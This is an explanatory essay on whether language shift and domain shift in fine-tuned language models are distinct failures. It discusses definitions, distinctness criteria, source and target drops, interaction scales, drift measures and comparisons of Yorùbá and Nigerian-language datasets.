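# Language Shift and Domain Shift in Fine-Tuned Language Models: Whether They Are Distinct Failures and How to Test It

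## What the two shifts are and what would make them distinct

A fine-tuned language model is a neural network that first learned to predict words in a very large body of text (pretraining) and that developers then trained further on examples of one task or behaviour. One example is a sentiment classifier fine-tuned on English product reviews from one online shop, each labelled positive or negative. If the test reviews are also in English and from the same shop, the test is in-distribution. If they come from somewhere else, it is out-of-distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) uses this term for any case where training and test data follow different distributions. Models usually score lower on out-of-distribution tests.

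Multilingual pretraining makes it useful to run an out-of-distribution test in a language absent from the fine-tuning data. A model such as XLM-R is pretrained on text in about 100 languages, so if it is fine-tuned to classify reviews only in English, it can still give usable answers on German ones. This is called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* (Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues, 2024) describes it as standard practice to fine-tune in a language with plenty of data, typically English, and test in a language for which the model was given no labelled examples. In the strict scheme of *A Corpus for Multilingual Document Classification in Eight Languages* (2018), the development data, which researchers use to pick the best version of the model, are also in the fine-tuning language.

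Language shift means that the test text is in a different language from the fine-tuning data, while the task and domain stay the same. Domain shift means that the test text comes from a different genre, topic area or platform, while the task and language stay the same. Under joint shift, both language and domain change.

| | Product reviews | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| English | in-distribution | domain shift |
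| German | language shift | joint shift |

Real tests do not always fit clearly into one cell. In *Bridging the domain gap in cross-lingual document classification*, Lai, Oguz and colleagues (2019) trained one classifier on English Amazon reviews and tested it on Chinese Amazon reviews, which looks like language shift. They trained another on Yelp reviews and tested it on reviews from Dianping, a similar Chinese site. Whether the second test is language shift or joint shift depends on how narrowly one defines "domain".

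### Why "domain" is the vaguer word

People mostly agree on what language a text is in. *How Universal is Genre in Universal Dependencies?* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2021) notes that there is little dispute over the language labels in a large multilingual corpus but a good deal over the genre labels. *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (Ramponi and Plank, 2020) says there is no common ground on what "domain" means. In practice, the word tends to mean whatever coherent type of text a dataset contains.

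*Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), a survey, splits domain into provenance (where the text comes from), topic and genre, and warns that provenance may not help adapt a model unless it corresponds to topic or genre. Topic and genre labels are partly a matter of opinion. *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024) had several annotators label each text for both, and kept their individual labels instead of merging them. *Defining Boundaries* (2024), a translation study, found that domains also have linguistic properties that neither topic nor genre captures.

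Platform is also an unreliable label for a domain. Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, trained a part-of-speech tagger (a program that marks each word as a noun, verb and so on) on Wall Street Journal text and tested it on two samples of tweets. It tagged 92.26% of the words correctly in one sample and 67.16% in the other. Anyone who had only one of the samples would have drawn the wrong conclusion about Twitter as a domain.

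The period when the text was written and the source of the annotation also often change along with the domain, and both should be held fixed. Yang and colleagues mention an inference dataset in which sentence length had accidentally become a cue to the right label because of how the annotators wrote. A model that has learned this cue will do worse on any dataset without it, and the drop in performance will look like domain shift even if the genre is the same.

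### Inputs, label frequencies and the relation between them

The fine-tuning data and the test data can differ in the distribution of input texts, P(X), the frequency of labels, P(Y), and the relation of input to label, P(Y|X). Researchers call a change in P(X) covariate shift and a change in P(Y) label shift.

Any of the three changes can occur in a language shift or a domain shift. Switching to German reviews or to film reviews changes the inputs. Label frequencies change if nine in ten product reviews are positive but only half of the film reviews are. The relation between inputs and labels changes when the same words call for a different label, as when "unpredictable" is praise for a plot but a complaint about a car's steering.

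*Bridging Topic, Domain, and Language Shifts* (Waldis and Gurevych, 2023) treats all three as covariate shifts, but its measurements show that label distributions can also change. Those of the training and test data differed by 70.8 on the paper's scale in a stance-detection task whose domains were social media, news and a debating platform, and by 0.0 in a set of Amazon reviews. Performance drops on the stance task therefore mix the effects of new text and new label frequencies, unlike drops on the reviews.

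The same review set allows a rare direct comparison of the two shifts because it covers four languages and three product groups. Waldis and Gurevych turned each review into a vector that represents its meaning, sorted the vectors into two clusters, and checked how well the clusters matched the split into training and test data. The agreement was 72.4 when they split the data by product group and 0.07 when they split it by language. Surface features, such as length and readability, differed more across languages. Average length differed by 60.0 words across languages and by 6.5 across product groups. So the domain shift changed what the reviews were about, while the language shift changed their form. However, the 0.07 may partly reflect the encoder, which belongs to a family trained to give translations similar vectors, and word counts are a doubtful measure for Japanese, which does not put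 spaces between words.

Formal definitions separate language shift from domain shift more clearly for older systems, which had a separate vocabulary for each language, than for current ones. Ramponi and Plank define a domain as a feature space together with a distribution P(X) over it, and a task as a label space together with P(Y|X). Ordinary domain shift changes P(X) but leaves the feature space the same. In cross-lingual learning, they note, the feature space itself changes drastically, because alphabet, vocabulary and word order can all differ. That would make the two shifts distinct by definition. But XLM-R splits text in every language into pieces from one shared vocabulary, so for such a model German reviews are an unfamiliar region of the same space.

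Holding the task fixed across languages is also difficult. In the textbook setting, P(Y|X) stays the same and only the distribution of inputs changes. Lai and colleagues doubt that this ever happens across languages, writing that "No task is ever identical in two languages". A Chinese customer may express dissatisfaction differently from an American one, and French newspapers cover different subjects from English ones, so a gap would remain even with perfect translation. It is also not obvious how to check whether P(Y|X) stays the same across languages. An English sentence can appear in both a product review and a film review, so one can compare its labels. But a German sentence almost never appears in the English data, so one must first judge which English sentences are equivalent translations of it.

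### When a test across languages is also a test across domains

This problem is easiest to see in grammatical parsing. A treebank is a collection of sentences annotated with their grammatical structure, and the Universal Dependencies project publishes treebanks for well over a hundred languages under one annotation scheme. Researchers often train a parser on the English treebank and test it on the others. Choenni and colleagues point out that the commonly used English treebank, GUM, covers nine domains, including Wikipedia, fiction and spoken language, whereas the Yorùbá and Wolof treebanks contain only Bible text. If a parser does badly on Yorùbá, we can't tell from its score whether the cause is the language or the biblical text.

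The example needs correcting, but the point still holds. Universal Dependencies' *UD Yoruba YTB* lists 317 sentences from parts of the Bible and Wikipedia. Its *UD Wolof WTB* describes text from four websites that includes news, fiction, biography and encyclopedia articles as well as religious writing, although the genre field on the same page lists only "bible, wiki". Gothic is a pure case, since the only genre listed in *UD Gothic PROIEL* is the Bible. For comparison, *UD English GUM* lists twelve genres, from academic writing to email.

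The problem also affects modern, well-documented languages. Plank charted genres against languages for an earlier release and found newswire in almost every language, but not in English, because most of the English data came from the web. Hindi and Tamil had only newswire. Anyone who trained on the English data of that release and tested on Hindi changed the genre along with the language, probably without meaning to.

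Tracking genre more carefully would help, but the existing labels are too coarse for that. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues examined 200 treebanks with 18 genre labels and found that only about 36% of the treebanks contain a single genre. The rest mix up to ten, mostly without marking which sentence belongs to which genre, and only 8.25% of all sentences have sentence-level labels. The labels also have no official descriptions, and "government" covers both modern political speeches and the inscriptions of Assyrian kings from around 900 BCE.

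One way to separate language from domain is to use parallel data, which has the same sentences in every language. Twenty of the treebanks are parallel, with equal shares of news and Wikipedia, but they contain only test data, and translation can itself change how hard a sentence is. Another way is to vary the training data. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues report a study by Stymne that did this to find the best training data for parsing speech and tweets. When the training data had to come from another language, data in the target genre worked better than data in other genres. But data in the target language worked best, whatever its genre. For parsing, at least, both factors matter and language matters more, but this difference in size doesn't show that the two shifts are different kinds of failure.

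### Five criteria of distinctness

Calling the two shifts distinct failures can mean several things. These meanings are worth separating because evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

1. Separate drops: each shift lowers the score when it occurs alone.
2. Selective change: some change to the model alters the drop under one shift and leaves the drop under the other as it was.
3. Different errors: the mistakes differ in kind, and not only in number.
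4. Different remedies: what repairs one drop does not repair the other.
5. Different rankings: the models that hold up best under language shift are not the ones that hold up best under domain shift.

Separate drops in score under each shift are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are the weakest evidence that the two failures are distinct. Suppose the sentiment classifier fails whenever a review contains many words that were rare in its training data. German reviews are full of such words, and English film reviews contain some. Each shift would lower the score on its own, but both drops would come from the same failure, and any fix for rare words would correct both.

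Interventions that change one drop but not the other give more direct evidence about causes. If further pretraining on German text closes the gap on German product reviews and does nothing for English film reviews, the two drops cannot come from exactly the same weakness, though the errors might still look alike, for example because the classifier overlooks negation in both. A single selective change can also mislead. If the language drop is 30 points and the domain drop is 3, a slight general improvement may be clear in the larger drop but lost in the noise of the smaller one. It is much more convincing to find one change that affects only the language drop and another that affects only the domain drop. Neuropsychologists look for the same pattern in patients with brain injuries and call it a double dissociation.

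Different errors are weak evidence of distinct failures because the texts themselves differ. Film reviews, unlike most product reviews, contain plot summaries, which can describe terrible events even when the review is positive. A classifier with one general weakness could therefore make quite different-looking mistakes on the two kinds of review.

Remedies overlap with selective change, since a remedy is itself a change to the model or its training, but the two criteria can lead to different conclusions. For example, switching off a group of internal units might ruin the German score while leaving the score on English film reviews unchanged. That change is highly selective but repairs nothing, and the practical remedy for both drops could still be a few hundred labelled examples of the target text. Conversely, people may use different remedies only because different tools exist. Good translation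 systems turn German into English, but no equally reliable tool turns film reviews into product reviews.

Model rankings are perhaps the easiest results to misread. If one model saw more German during pretraining and another saw more film criticism, the first will hold up better on German and the second on film criticism, even though both fail for the same reason, which is too little training text like the target. Matching rankings also prove little. A stronger model tends to be stronger everywhere, so two unrelated failures can produce the same ranking.

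### Language as one more domain

Some researchers would object to treating language shift and domain shift as separate categories. Plank proposes replacing the hard category of domain with a "variety space" whose many dimensions include genre, topic, the writer's age, and language or dialect. A dataset is a sample from this space, P(X, Y|V), where V stands for all those factors, known and unknown. In this view, English film reviews and German product reviews both lie at some distance from English product reviews, and cross-lingual learning is "an extreme case of adaptation". Other definitions suggest a similar view without arguing for it. Yang and colleagues count a document as out-of-distribution if its "vocabulary or language" lies outside the training distribution. *Predicting Machine Translation Performance on Low-Resource Languages* (2024) describes domain shift as what happens when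 a model is given text with unfamiliar vocabulary and writing style, which would cover German as well as slang.

Results from Plank's tagger illustrate this view, as accuracy appears to decline gradually, without a sharp break. The tagger scored 97.85% on Wall Street Journal text, about 92% on emails and web answers, 67.16% on the harder tweets, 47.33% on Portuguese and 38.00% on Danish. Over the same range, the share of words absent from the training data rose from 20% for the newspaper to around 90% for the foreign languages.

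However, the slope depends heavily on the test sets at its far end. Accuracy correlated with the share of unknown words at −0.70 over all the test sets, but when Plank left out the foreign languages and the harder tweets, the correlation was 0.23 and no longer significant. The share of unknown words therefore distinguishes Danish from email but does not explain why one kind of English is harder than another. The tagger was also trained only on English, so its failure on Danish is weak evidence about how well a multilingual model trained on a lot of Danish would transfer a task to it.

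Language shift also comes in degrees, and here the view has better support. *Defining Boundaries* reports that when researchers fine-tuned a translation model on English–Spanish text from one domain, the gains in other language pairs shrank as linguistic distance increased. But it also found that the characteristics of the domains limited transfer between domains more than the languages did.

The two shifts can be distinct failures even within one space of many dimensions. Latitude and altitude both make a place colder by degrees, but for different reasons. Denying that the shifts are distinct requires a stronger claim than Plank's, namely that there is a single scale of distance from the fine-tuning data and only the position on it matters. This claim can be tested, because it implies that errors become more numerous with distance without changing in kind, that one remedy works for both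 shifts, and that models rank the same under both. It also needs a measure of distance, and the obvious candidates give conflicting results. When distance is measured by unknown words, a German product review is much further from the English ones than an English film review is. When it is measured by the meaning vectors of Waldis and Gurevych, reviews in different languages are very close together and the product groups are far apart.

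## How to measure each drop and their combination

The smallest test that separates the two shifts uses two languages, two domains and one fine-tuned model. Researchers fine-tune the model on data from one cell, for example English reviews, and test it in all four. With news as the second domain, the other three cells are German reviews (language shift), English news (domain shift) and German news (joint shift). Write s(cell) for this model's score in a cell. Then:

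- source drop in a cell = s(English reviews) − s(cell)
- interaction = drop in German news − drop in German reviews − drop in English news

A positive interaction means that the joint shift lowers the score by more than the sum of the two separate drops. An interaction of zero means that the joint drop equals that sum. A negative interaction means that the two drops overlap, or that the score could not fall much further.

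The source drop compares the model's score in a new cell with its score at home. One can also compare it with what a model would have scored if developers had fine-tuned it on the target. Write t(cell) for the score of a model fine-tuned and tested in the same cell. Then:

- target drop in a cell = t(cell) − s(cell)

The interaction formula also works for target drops. But measuring target drops requires labelled training data in every cell and four fine-tuned models instead of one, and people usually use transfer because they lack labelled data in the target.

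### Hard tests can look like failed transfer

*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) uses a thought experiment to show why the source drop can mislead. A model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C, so its source drop is 15 each time. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, and a model trained on C scores 70 on C, so the target drop is 5 for B and −5 for C. The model trained on A outscores the model trained on C when both are tested on C, so the 15-point source drop there reflects a hard test rather than a failure to transfer.

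A simple identity links the two drops:

- source drop = target drop + (t(source) − t(target))

Calderon and colleagues call the term in brackets the in-domain difference. It compares two models, each tested on the kind of data it was trained on, so it does not measure transfer. It is positive when the target test is harder than the source test.

The source drop can also hide a failure. Suppose a model trained on the hard domain C scores 70 there and 85 on the easy domain A. The score rises by 15 points, so there appears to be no problem, but a model trained on A would have scored 90 on A.

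Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 domain shifts across seven tasks and 21 models, with equal amounts of labelled data for each domain of a task. For fine-tuned models, the in-domain difference explained between 27% and 96% of the variation in source drops, depending on the task, and between 2% and 60% of the variation in target drops. Part of the source-drop result follows from the definition, because the source drop is the in-domain difference plus the target drop. But the target drop is also the source drop minus that difference, so arithmetic alone doesn't explain why the range for source drops is so much higher.

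Difficulty explains the smallest share of the variation in source drops on tasks where shifts do the most damage. When transfer barely lowers performance, nearly all the visible variation comes from differences in difficulty. In question generation, where models write a question to fit a given answer, the average drop was only 0.17 points and difficulty explained 96% of the variation. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, where models judge the opinion expressed about each feature of a product, the average drop was 23 points and difficulty explained 27%.

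Measuring a shift in both directions and averaging the drops removes the problem. If researchers also fine-tune a model on German reviews and test it on English ones, the in-domain difference is added in one direction and subtracted in the other, so it cancels and the average source drop equals the average target drop. The problem remains for claims about one direction, such as English to German, which are usually the ones people care about.

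Two translation studies show the difference between a source drop and a target drop. *Leveraging the Cross-Domain & Cross-Linguistic Corpus for Low Resource NMT* (2025) fine-tuned a model on government text to translate Bhili, an Indian language, into Hindi. The model scored 60.09 on government text and 33.40 on school textbooks, on a scale that measures overlap with a reference translation. This source drop of almost 27 points combines the loss from transfer with any added difficulty of translating textbooks. *EnSiTa* (2026), a trilingual translation benchmark, compares scores on the same test. A pretrained translation model scored 60.4 on film subtitles after fine-tuning on subtitles, and 56.9 after fine-tuning on the best of the other domains. This target drop of 3.5 points was the largest for that model in the benchmark when measured against the best other domain. Fine-tuning on a worse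 domain would have produced a larger drop.

The target drop also has a weakness, which matters more for languages than for domains. A model fine-tuned on Yorùbá news may score badly because the news is difficult, because the labels are noisy, or because the pretrained model saw very little Yorùbá. In the last case, a model fine-tuned on English may do just as badly, and the target drop will be close to zero even though both models handle Yorùbá poorly. This is because the target drop measures how much performance is lost by fine-tuning on source data instead of target data, and leaves out whatever the pretrained model lacked. A study that reports only target drops can therefore miss a serious language failure, and reporting only source drops can suggest a failure that doesn't exist. When the same test items exist in several languages, a hardness-adjusted transfer score offers another correction.

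### A worked example

The scores below are invented. The second column shows scores for a model fine-tuned only on English reviews. Each score in the third column is for a model fine-tuned on data from the cell it is tested on.

| Cell | Model from English reviews | Model fine-tuned in the cell | Source drop | Target drop | In-domain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reviews | 92 | 92 | | | |
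| German reviews | 86 | 90 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| English news | 84 | 91 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| German news | 70 | 78 | 22 | 8 | 14 |
| Interaction | | | 8 | −3 | 11 |

The source drops are 6 points for language shift, 8 for domain shift, and 22 for both together. If the separate drops added up, German news would score 78 instead of 70. Judging by these drops alone, the two shifts would appear to make each other worse by 8 points.

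But that conclusion depends on measuring drops in percentage points. A fall from 92% to 86% correct nearly doubles the errors, from 8 to 14 in every hundred, while a fall from 52% to 46% increases them by only an eighth, from 48 to 54. Statisticians therefore often convert a proportion p to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. In log-odds, the three drops from the source score are about 0.63, 0.78 and 1.60, and the interaction is only about 0.18. If there were no interaction in log-odds, the expected score on German news would be 73.7%, so the unexplained shortfall is 3.7 percentage points instead of 8.

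Other scales give other answers:

| What adds up if there is no interaction | Predicted score on German news | Shortfall at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 78.0 | 8.0 |
| Logarithm of the share correct | 78.5 | 8.5 |
| Log-odds | 73.7 | 3.7 |
| Logarithm of the share wrong | 72.0 | 2.0 |

*Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines "no interaction" separately for plain differences, logarithms of a probability and log-odds. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows why the scale matters with a simulation of 1,000 data points in which the effects of two causes add up exactly on a logarithmic scale. A regression on the logarithm of the outcome estimated the interaction at −0.018, indistinguishable from zero, but a regression on the raw outcome gave a significant interaction in the same data.

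Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some change of scale makes the effects additive. The interaction in the example is removable. German lowers the score from 92 to 86 in reviews and from 84 to 70 in news, and stretching the scale above 86 by the right amount would make the two drops equal. An interaction is removable in any two-by-two table where each shift lowers the score whether or not the other shift is present. It would not be removable if German lowered the score on reviews but raised it on news, because a rescaling that keeps scores in order cannot turn a rise into a fall.

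Which scale to use depends on the question. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study of lung cancer in which smoking multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos by 10.2 and both together by 43.1. Adding the two effects predicts 30.9 and multiplying them predicts 221.3, so the joint risk was slightly above the first prediction and far below the second. They note that biological knowledge that would favour one scale is rarely available. But the researchers wanted to know whether workers exposed to asbestos needed special help to stop smoking. That depended on the number of extra cancers, which favours adding. Similarly, someone about to classify 10,000 German news articles should count in percentage points, because a combined drop 8 points larger than the sum of the separate drops means 800 more errors. Someone asking whether the two shifts share a cause has no such reason to prefer percentage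 points, and should check whether the conclusion holds on more than one scale.

The target drops are 4, 7 and 8, which changes the conclusion again. The interaction is now −3, so the joint drop is smaller than the sum of the two separate drops. The identity from the previous section explains the reversal, because it splits the source drops' interaction of 8 into −3 from transfer and 11 from difficulty. Even the model fine-tuned on German news scores only 78 on German news, so most of the 22-point source drop does not come from fine-tuning on English reviews.

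This second result is less sensitive to scale. In log-odds, the target drops are about 0.38, 0.66 and 0.42, which gives an interaction of about −0.62, with the same sign as before. But the order of the drops changes, because the joint shift now produces a smaller drop than the move to English news. It is safe to say that the losses from transfer do not compound in this example, but not that the joint shift has the largest target drop.

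### Why "worse" needs a common measure of size

In the example, domain shift causes a larger drop than language shift, whichever kind of drop is measured. This doesn't show that domain shift is worse in general, because replacing German with Yorùbá, or news with reviews of another product, could easily reverse the order. To compare the shifts in general, researchers would first need to match them in size, which requires a measure that applies to both.

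One proposal breaks distance into parts. Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, measure three kinds of drift between a test text and the training data:

- Vocabulary drift is the average of −log P(w) over the text's content words, such as nouns and verbs, where P(w) is the word's frequency among content words in the training data. Rare words give high values, so replacing "dog" with "beagle" increases the drift even though the meaning hardly changes.
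- Structural drift ignores the words and looks only at their parts of speech. It is the average of −log P(tag | previous four tags), with the probabilities taken from the training data. A sentence built in an unusual way scores high even if all its words are common.
- Semantic drift looks for words that keep their form but change their meaning, such as "sick" for "ill" and "sick" for "excellent". A pretrained model turns each occurrence of a word into a vector based on its context, and the measure is the average distance between a word's vectors in the test text and in the training data.

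Chang and colleagues then tested whether drift predicts accuracy. They fine-tuned English models on one domain. Using test examples from that domain, they fitted a regression that estimated from an example's drift how likely the model was to get it right. They then applied the regression to other domains and compared the predicted accuracy with the actual accuracy. The table gives the prediction error as a percentage of the error from assuming no drop in accuracy, so a value above 100% means the regression did worse than that assumption.

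| Measure | Reviews of other products | Reviews from later years | Inference on other text sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary drift | 51.8% | 105.8% | 81.5% |
| Structural drift | 91.4% | 146.1% | 80.6% |
| Semantic drift | 58.4% | 110.4% | 79.1% |
| All three | 52.4% | 84.8% | 81.0% |

Vocabulary drift cut the baseline error by almost half when the product changed, but did worse than the baseline when the year changed. Only the combination beat the baseline in all three settings. Accuracy fell by only 1.04, 0.20 and 1.83 points on average, so there was little to predict. Given one example that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the three measures together ranked the pair correctly 53% to 60% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Distances computed from the fine-tuned model's vectors ranked 68% to 83% of pairs correctly, but predicted accuracy poorly, with more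 than twice the baseline error on later years.

Part of the trouble may be that researchers usually try to predict the source drop, which includes difficulty. Calderon and colleagues found that differences in word frequency between domains tracked the target drop better than the source drop. In sentiment analysis the rank correlations were 0.73 and 0.43, but in question answering both were about zero. *EnSiTa* found that domain distance had a less visible effect on transfer in pretrained translation models than in a model trained from scratch. Distance still affected how much a pretrained model forgot. When the researchers increased its fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 25,000 sentences, its score on a general test fell by 7.2 points if the sentences came from the Bible and by 2.1 if they came from government text.

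So even within English, the same amount of drift does not always cause the same drop in performance. A common measure for both shifts would also have to work across languages, and two of the three drift measures do not.

Vocabulary drift doesn't work between English and German because most German words never occur in English reviews, so their training frequency is zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Assigning unseen words a small frequency avoids this, but then almost any German text gets a similar, very high value, and German reviews score about as far from English reviews as German news does. Counting the word pieces of a shared multilingual vocabulary avoids most of the zeros, but the result would depend heavily on spelling and script. Japanese would score as much more distant than German even if a model handled both equally well.

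Measuring semantic drift requires the same word form in both texts. English and German share some forms, but not always with the same meaning ("Gift" is German for "poison"). The measure would pick up these coincidences and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. Researchers could instead compare the vectors of translated word pairs, but the encoder might have been trained to make those distances small. The same doubt applies to the clustering result of Waldis and Gurevych.

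Structural drift is the most promising of the three measures, because languages can share a set of part-of-speech tags, as they do in Universal Dependencies. One could train the tag model on English reviews and apply it to German reviews. Verbs at the end of German subordinate clauses would raise the drift, but so would tagging errors. Chang and colleagues tested the measure only on English, and it was the weakest predictor of the three for new product categories. A unit of drift caused by German word order may not reduce a model's performance by the same amount as a unit caused by the style of news.

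### Measuring the domain gap and leaving the language gap

Another approach is to translate texts into one language before comparing them. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2019) do this in *The Source-Target Domain Mismatch Problem in Machine Translation* because they consider direct comparison of text collections in different languages an open research question. They compare texts originally written in English with English translations of texts originally written in another language. They represent each text as a mix of topics, then divide the average similarity between the two sets by the average similarity within them. A score of 1 means the topics match, and 0 means they have nothing in common. In a controlled test, the score rose from 0.29 when one set was parliamentary debate and the other was film subtitles to 0.99 when both were parliamentary debate.

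On posts from one social media platform, the score was 0.81 for German and English, 0.64 for Nepali and English, and 0.61 for Japanese and English. Traces of translation probably do not explain these gaps, at least for German. A classifier given only the topics distinguished original English from English that had been translated into German and back 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. It distinguished texts of English origin from texts of German origin 64% of the time.

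This method shows how much domain shift a supposed language shift contains. It can't measure the size of the language shift itself, because translation removes the difference in language. People who write in Japanese discuss different things from people who write in English, even on the same platform, so a test that moves from English to Japanese posts also changes the domain. News has the same problem. In a standard set of translated news, the score was 0.79 for German but 0.65 for Chinese, because the Chinese articles contained much more local news.

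Conversely, measures of language distance can pick up differences in domain. *Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) uses a model's internal representations to choose the best language to transfer from. When the researchers represented the target languages with Bible text and the source languages with ordinary training data, the rankings for named entity recognition (finding names of people, places and organisations) became much more mixed. They recommend matching the domains first.

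Researchers can, however, compare the size of a domain gap in one language with its size in another. *Corpus Similarity Measures Remain Robust Across Diverse Languages* (2022) found that measures based on word or character frequency work well within each of 39 languages. Li, Dunn and Nini (2022) then used this method in *Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages* to compare tweets with Wikipedia articles. They took the 5,000 most frequent features in each language, correlated their frequencies in pairs of 10,000-word samples, and standardised the results because raw values run higher in some languages. The gap between tweets and Wikipedia was similar across the 60 languages. The standardised values describe only the relative positions of text types within a language, so they cannot measure how far English is from German.

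Still, this helps with interpreting an interaction. If news differs from reviews more in German than in English, German news will score lower than expected even if the two shifts don't affect each other, because the domain shift is larger in German. The result for tweets and Wikipedia is reassuring, but the result for general web text differed. In Hindi, web text was almost indistinguishable from Wikipedia, in Amharic it overlapped with tweets, and in Tagalog it was separate from both. A two-by-two design that used web text as a domain would therefore test a different domain shift in each language.

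### What one two-by-two can establish

A two-by-two comparison supports claims about its own four cells. If the test sets in the invented example are large enough to rule out noise, a researcher could say that this model loses 6 points when the test data changes from English reviews to German reviews, and 8 when it changes from English reviews to English news. That meets the criterion of separate drops for this model and these datasets. The researcher could add that the model scores lower on German news than the separate drops predict, and that the difficulty of German news accounts for this.

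These claims hold only if the cells are otherwise alike. For a comparison of target drops, the four fine-tuning sets should have the same size, label frequencies and annotation rules. In *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2025) show how easily such details can produce a false result. They studied transfer across 28 languages in tasks that depend on word meaning, where training on more languages had seemed to help. They found that evaluation artefacts and the composition of the fine-tuning data explained the apparent benefit better than the number of languages did.

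One language pair doesn't represent language shift in general. German is related to English, shares its alphabet and has plenty of pretraining text, so a small drop on German is weak evidence of a small drop on Yorùbá or Tamil. If the drop on Yorùbá were large, it would still be unclear whether the grammar or the shortage of pretraining text was responsible.

One pair of genres is just as weak a basis for claims about domain. In the sentiment data of Calderon and colleagues, one large fine-tuned model had an average drop of 2.97 points, but its worst source drop was 13.92 and its worst target drop was 19.82. A researcher who tested only one of those pairs would have reported a severe domain problem. The starting domain also matters. In *YoNER* (2026), a Yorùbá dataset for named entity recognition, some English domains transferred better than others.

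The interaction alone also doesn't show whether the two drops have the same cause. Berrington de González and Cox warn that a statistical interaction does not imply a biological one, and the same caution applies to models. Suppose that language shift and domain shift each spoil a random 10% of otherwise correct answers, through separate and independent mechanisms. Out of 100 correct answers, 90 survive either shift alone and 81 survive both. The drops are 10, 10 and 19 percentage points, so the interaction is −1 point even though the failures are independent. The interaction can also be zero when both drops have the same cause, as with the classifier whose only weakness is rare words. If its accuracy falls in proportion to the number of rare words, and German adds some and news adds others, the two drops add up exactly to the combined drop.

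The interaction, whether zero or not, therefore can't show whether the shifts are distinct or share a cause. To tell which, researchers need to test whether one drop can change without the other.

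## Comparisons of existing datasets

Much of the published evidence on the two shifts comes from an easier test, which compares labelled datasets that already exist. Researchers fine-tune a model on each dataset and see which one gives the best score on the text they care about. They often compare data in the right language from the wrong domain with data from the right domain in the wrong language, so the result seems to show which shift lowers the score more. Two of these studies include Yorùbá, and their results seem to conflict.

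### Two studies that seem to disagree

*NollySenti* (Shode, Adelani and colleagues, 2023) compares three kinds of training data for classifying reviews of Nigerian films as positive or negative in Hausa, Igbo, Nigerian Pidgin and Yorùbá. The model, AfriBERTa-large, was pretrained on African languages. Fine-tuning it on tweets in the test language (12,000 to 19,000 per language) gave an average accuracy of 73.8%. Fine-tuning it on 25,000 English reviews from the film site IMDB gave 73.2%, while using only 1,300 English reviews of Nigerian films gave 79.5%. Accuracy was therefore 5.7 points higher with English data from the test domain than with data in the test language from another domain.

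*YoNER* covers named entity recognition in five kinds of Yorùbá text: the Bible, blogs, film dialogue, radio and Wikipedia. The researchers used AfroXLMR-large-76L, a model that covers 76 languages including Yorùbá. Its average F1 was 70.6 when fine-tuned on about 6,900 sentences of Yorùbá news, and 64.9 when fine-tuned on 14,900 sentences of English news. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses names or marks words that aren't names. The researchers concluded that transfer within a language is easier than transfer from another language, even when the domains differ.

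The contradiction mostly disappears once one writes down what changed between training and test.

| Study | Fine-tuning data | What changes at test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shode and colleagues | Tweets in the test language | Domain | 73.8 |
| Shode and colleagues | English reviews of Nigerian films | Language | 79.5 |
| Shode and colleagues | English IMDB reviews | Language, and domain slightly | 73.2 |
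| *YoNER* | Yorùbá news | Domain, except on the news test | 70.6 |
| *YoNER* | English news | Language and domain | 64.9 |

The film-review study compares domain shift with language shift. The entity study compares domain shift with joint shift, because English news differs from a Yorùbá blog in both language and domain. Unsurprisingly, a model does worse when the language changes as well as the domain. The two studies' results could both hold for the same model on the same task.

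The entity study has a closer parallel to the film-review comparison. It also fine-tuned models on English Wikipedia, web text and broadcast conversations, to match the Yorùbá Wikipedia, blog and radio tests. Only the Wikipedia data transferred best to its counterpart, so a matching domain helped much less than it did with film reviews. But the English web data was a poor source even for English. XLM-R-large reached an F1 of only 63.1 when trained and tested on it, compared with 93.7 on English news. A bad result on Yorùbá blogs may therefore be due more to that dataset than to the blog domain.

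### Why English film reviews did so well

Shode and colleagues found no online reviews written in the four test languages. They collected 1,900 reviews in English and paid professional translators to translate about 1,000 of them into Hausa, Igbo and Pidgin and about 1,500 into Yorùbá, so the test reviews are translations from the same pool as the English training reviews. Both sets come from the same websites and follow the same labelling rule, which counts ratings of 7 to 10 as positive and 0 to 4 as negative. Reviews of the same film may appear in both. The English reviews are therefore about as close in domain to the test reviews as a source can be, while the tweets differ from the test reviews in length, subject and annotation.

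This makes the study a poor guide to transfer from English reviews to reviews that Yorùbá speakers wrote themselves, but it isolates the language shift unusually well. The model scored 89.5% on the English versions of the test reviews, and its source drop in the other languages is 10.0 points. Models fine-tuned on reviews in the test language averaged 88.7%, so the target drop is 9.2 points. The target drop from tweets is 14.9 points. For this model and these datasets, each shift lowers the score on its own, which meets the criterion of separate drops. The larger drop for domain reflects the choice of tweets as the other domain.

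The IMDB result shows how much a small domain difference can matter. Training on Hollywood reviews from IMDB gave a score 6.3 points lower than training on Nigerian film reviews, even though the genre was the same and there were about 19 times as many IMDB reviews. Shode and colleagues suggest that differences in writing style and vocabulary are responsible, and quote a review full of Nigerian names that a Hollywood reviewer would rarely use.

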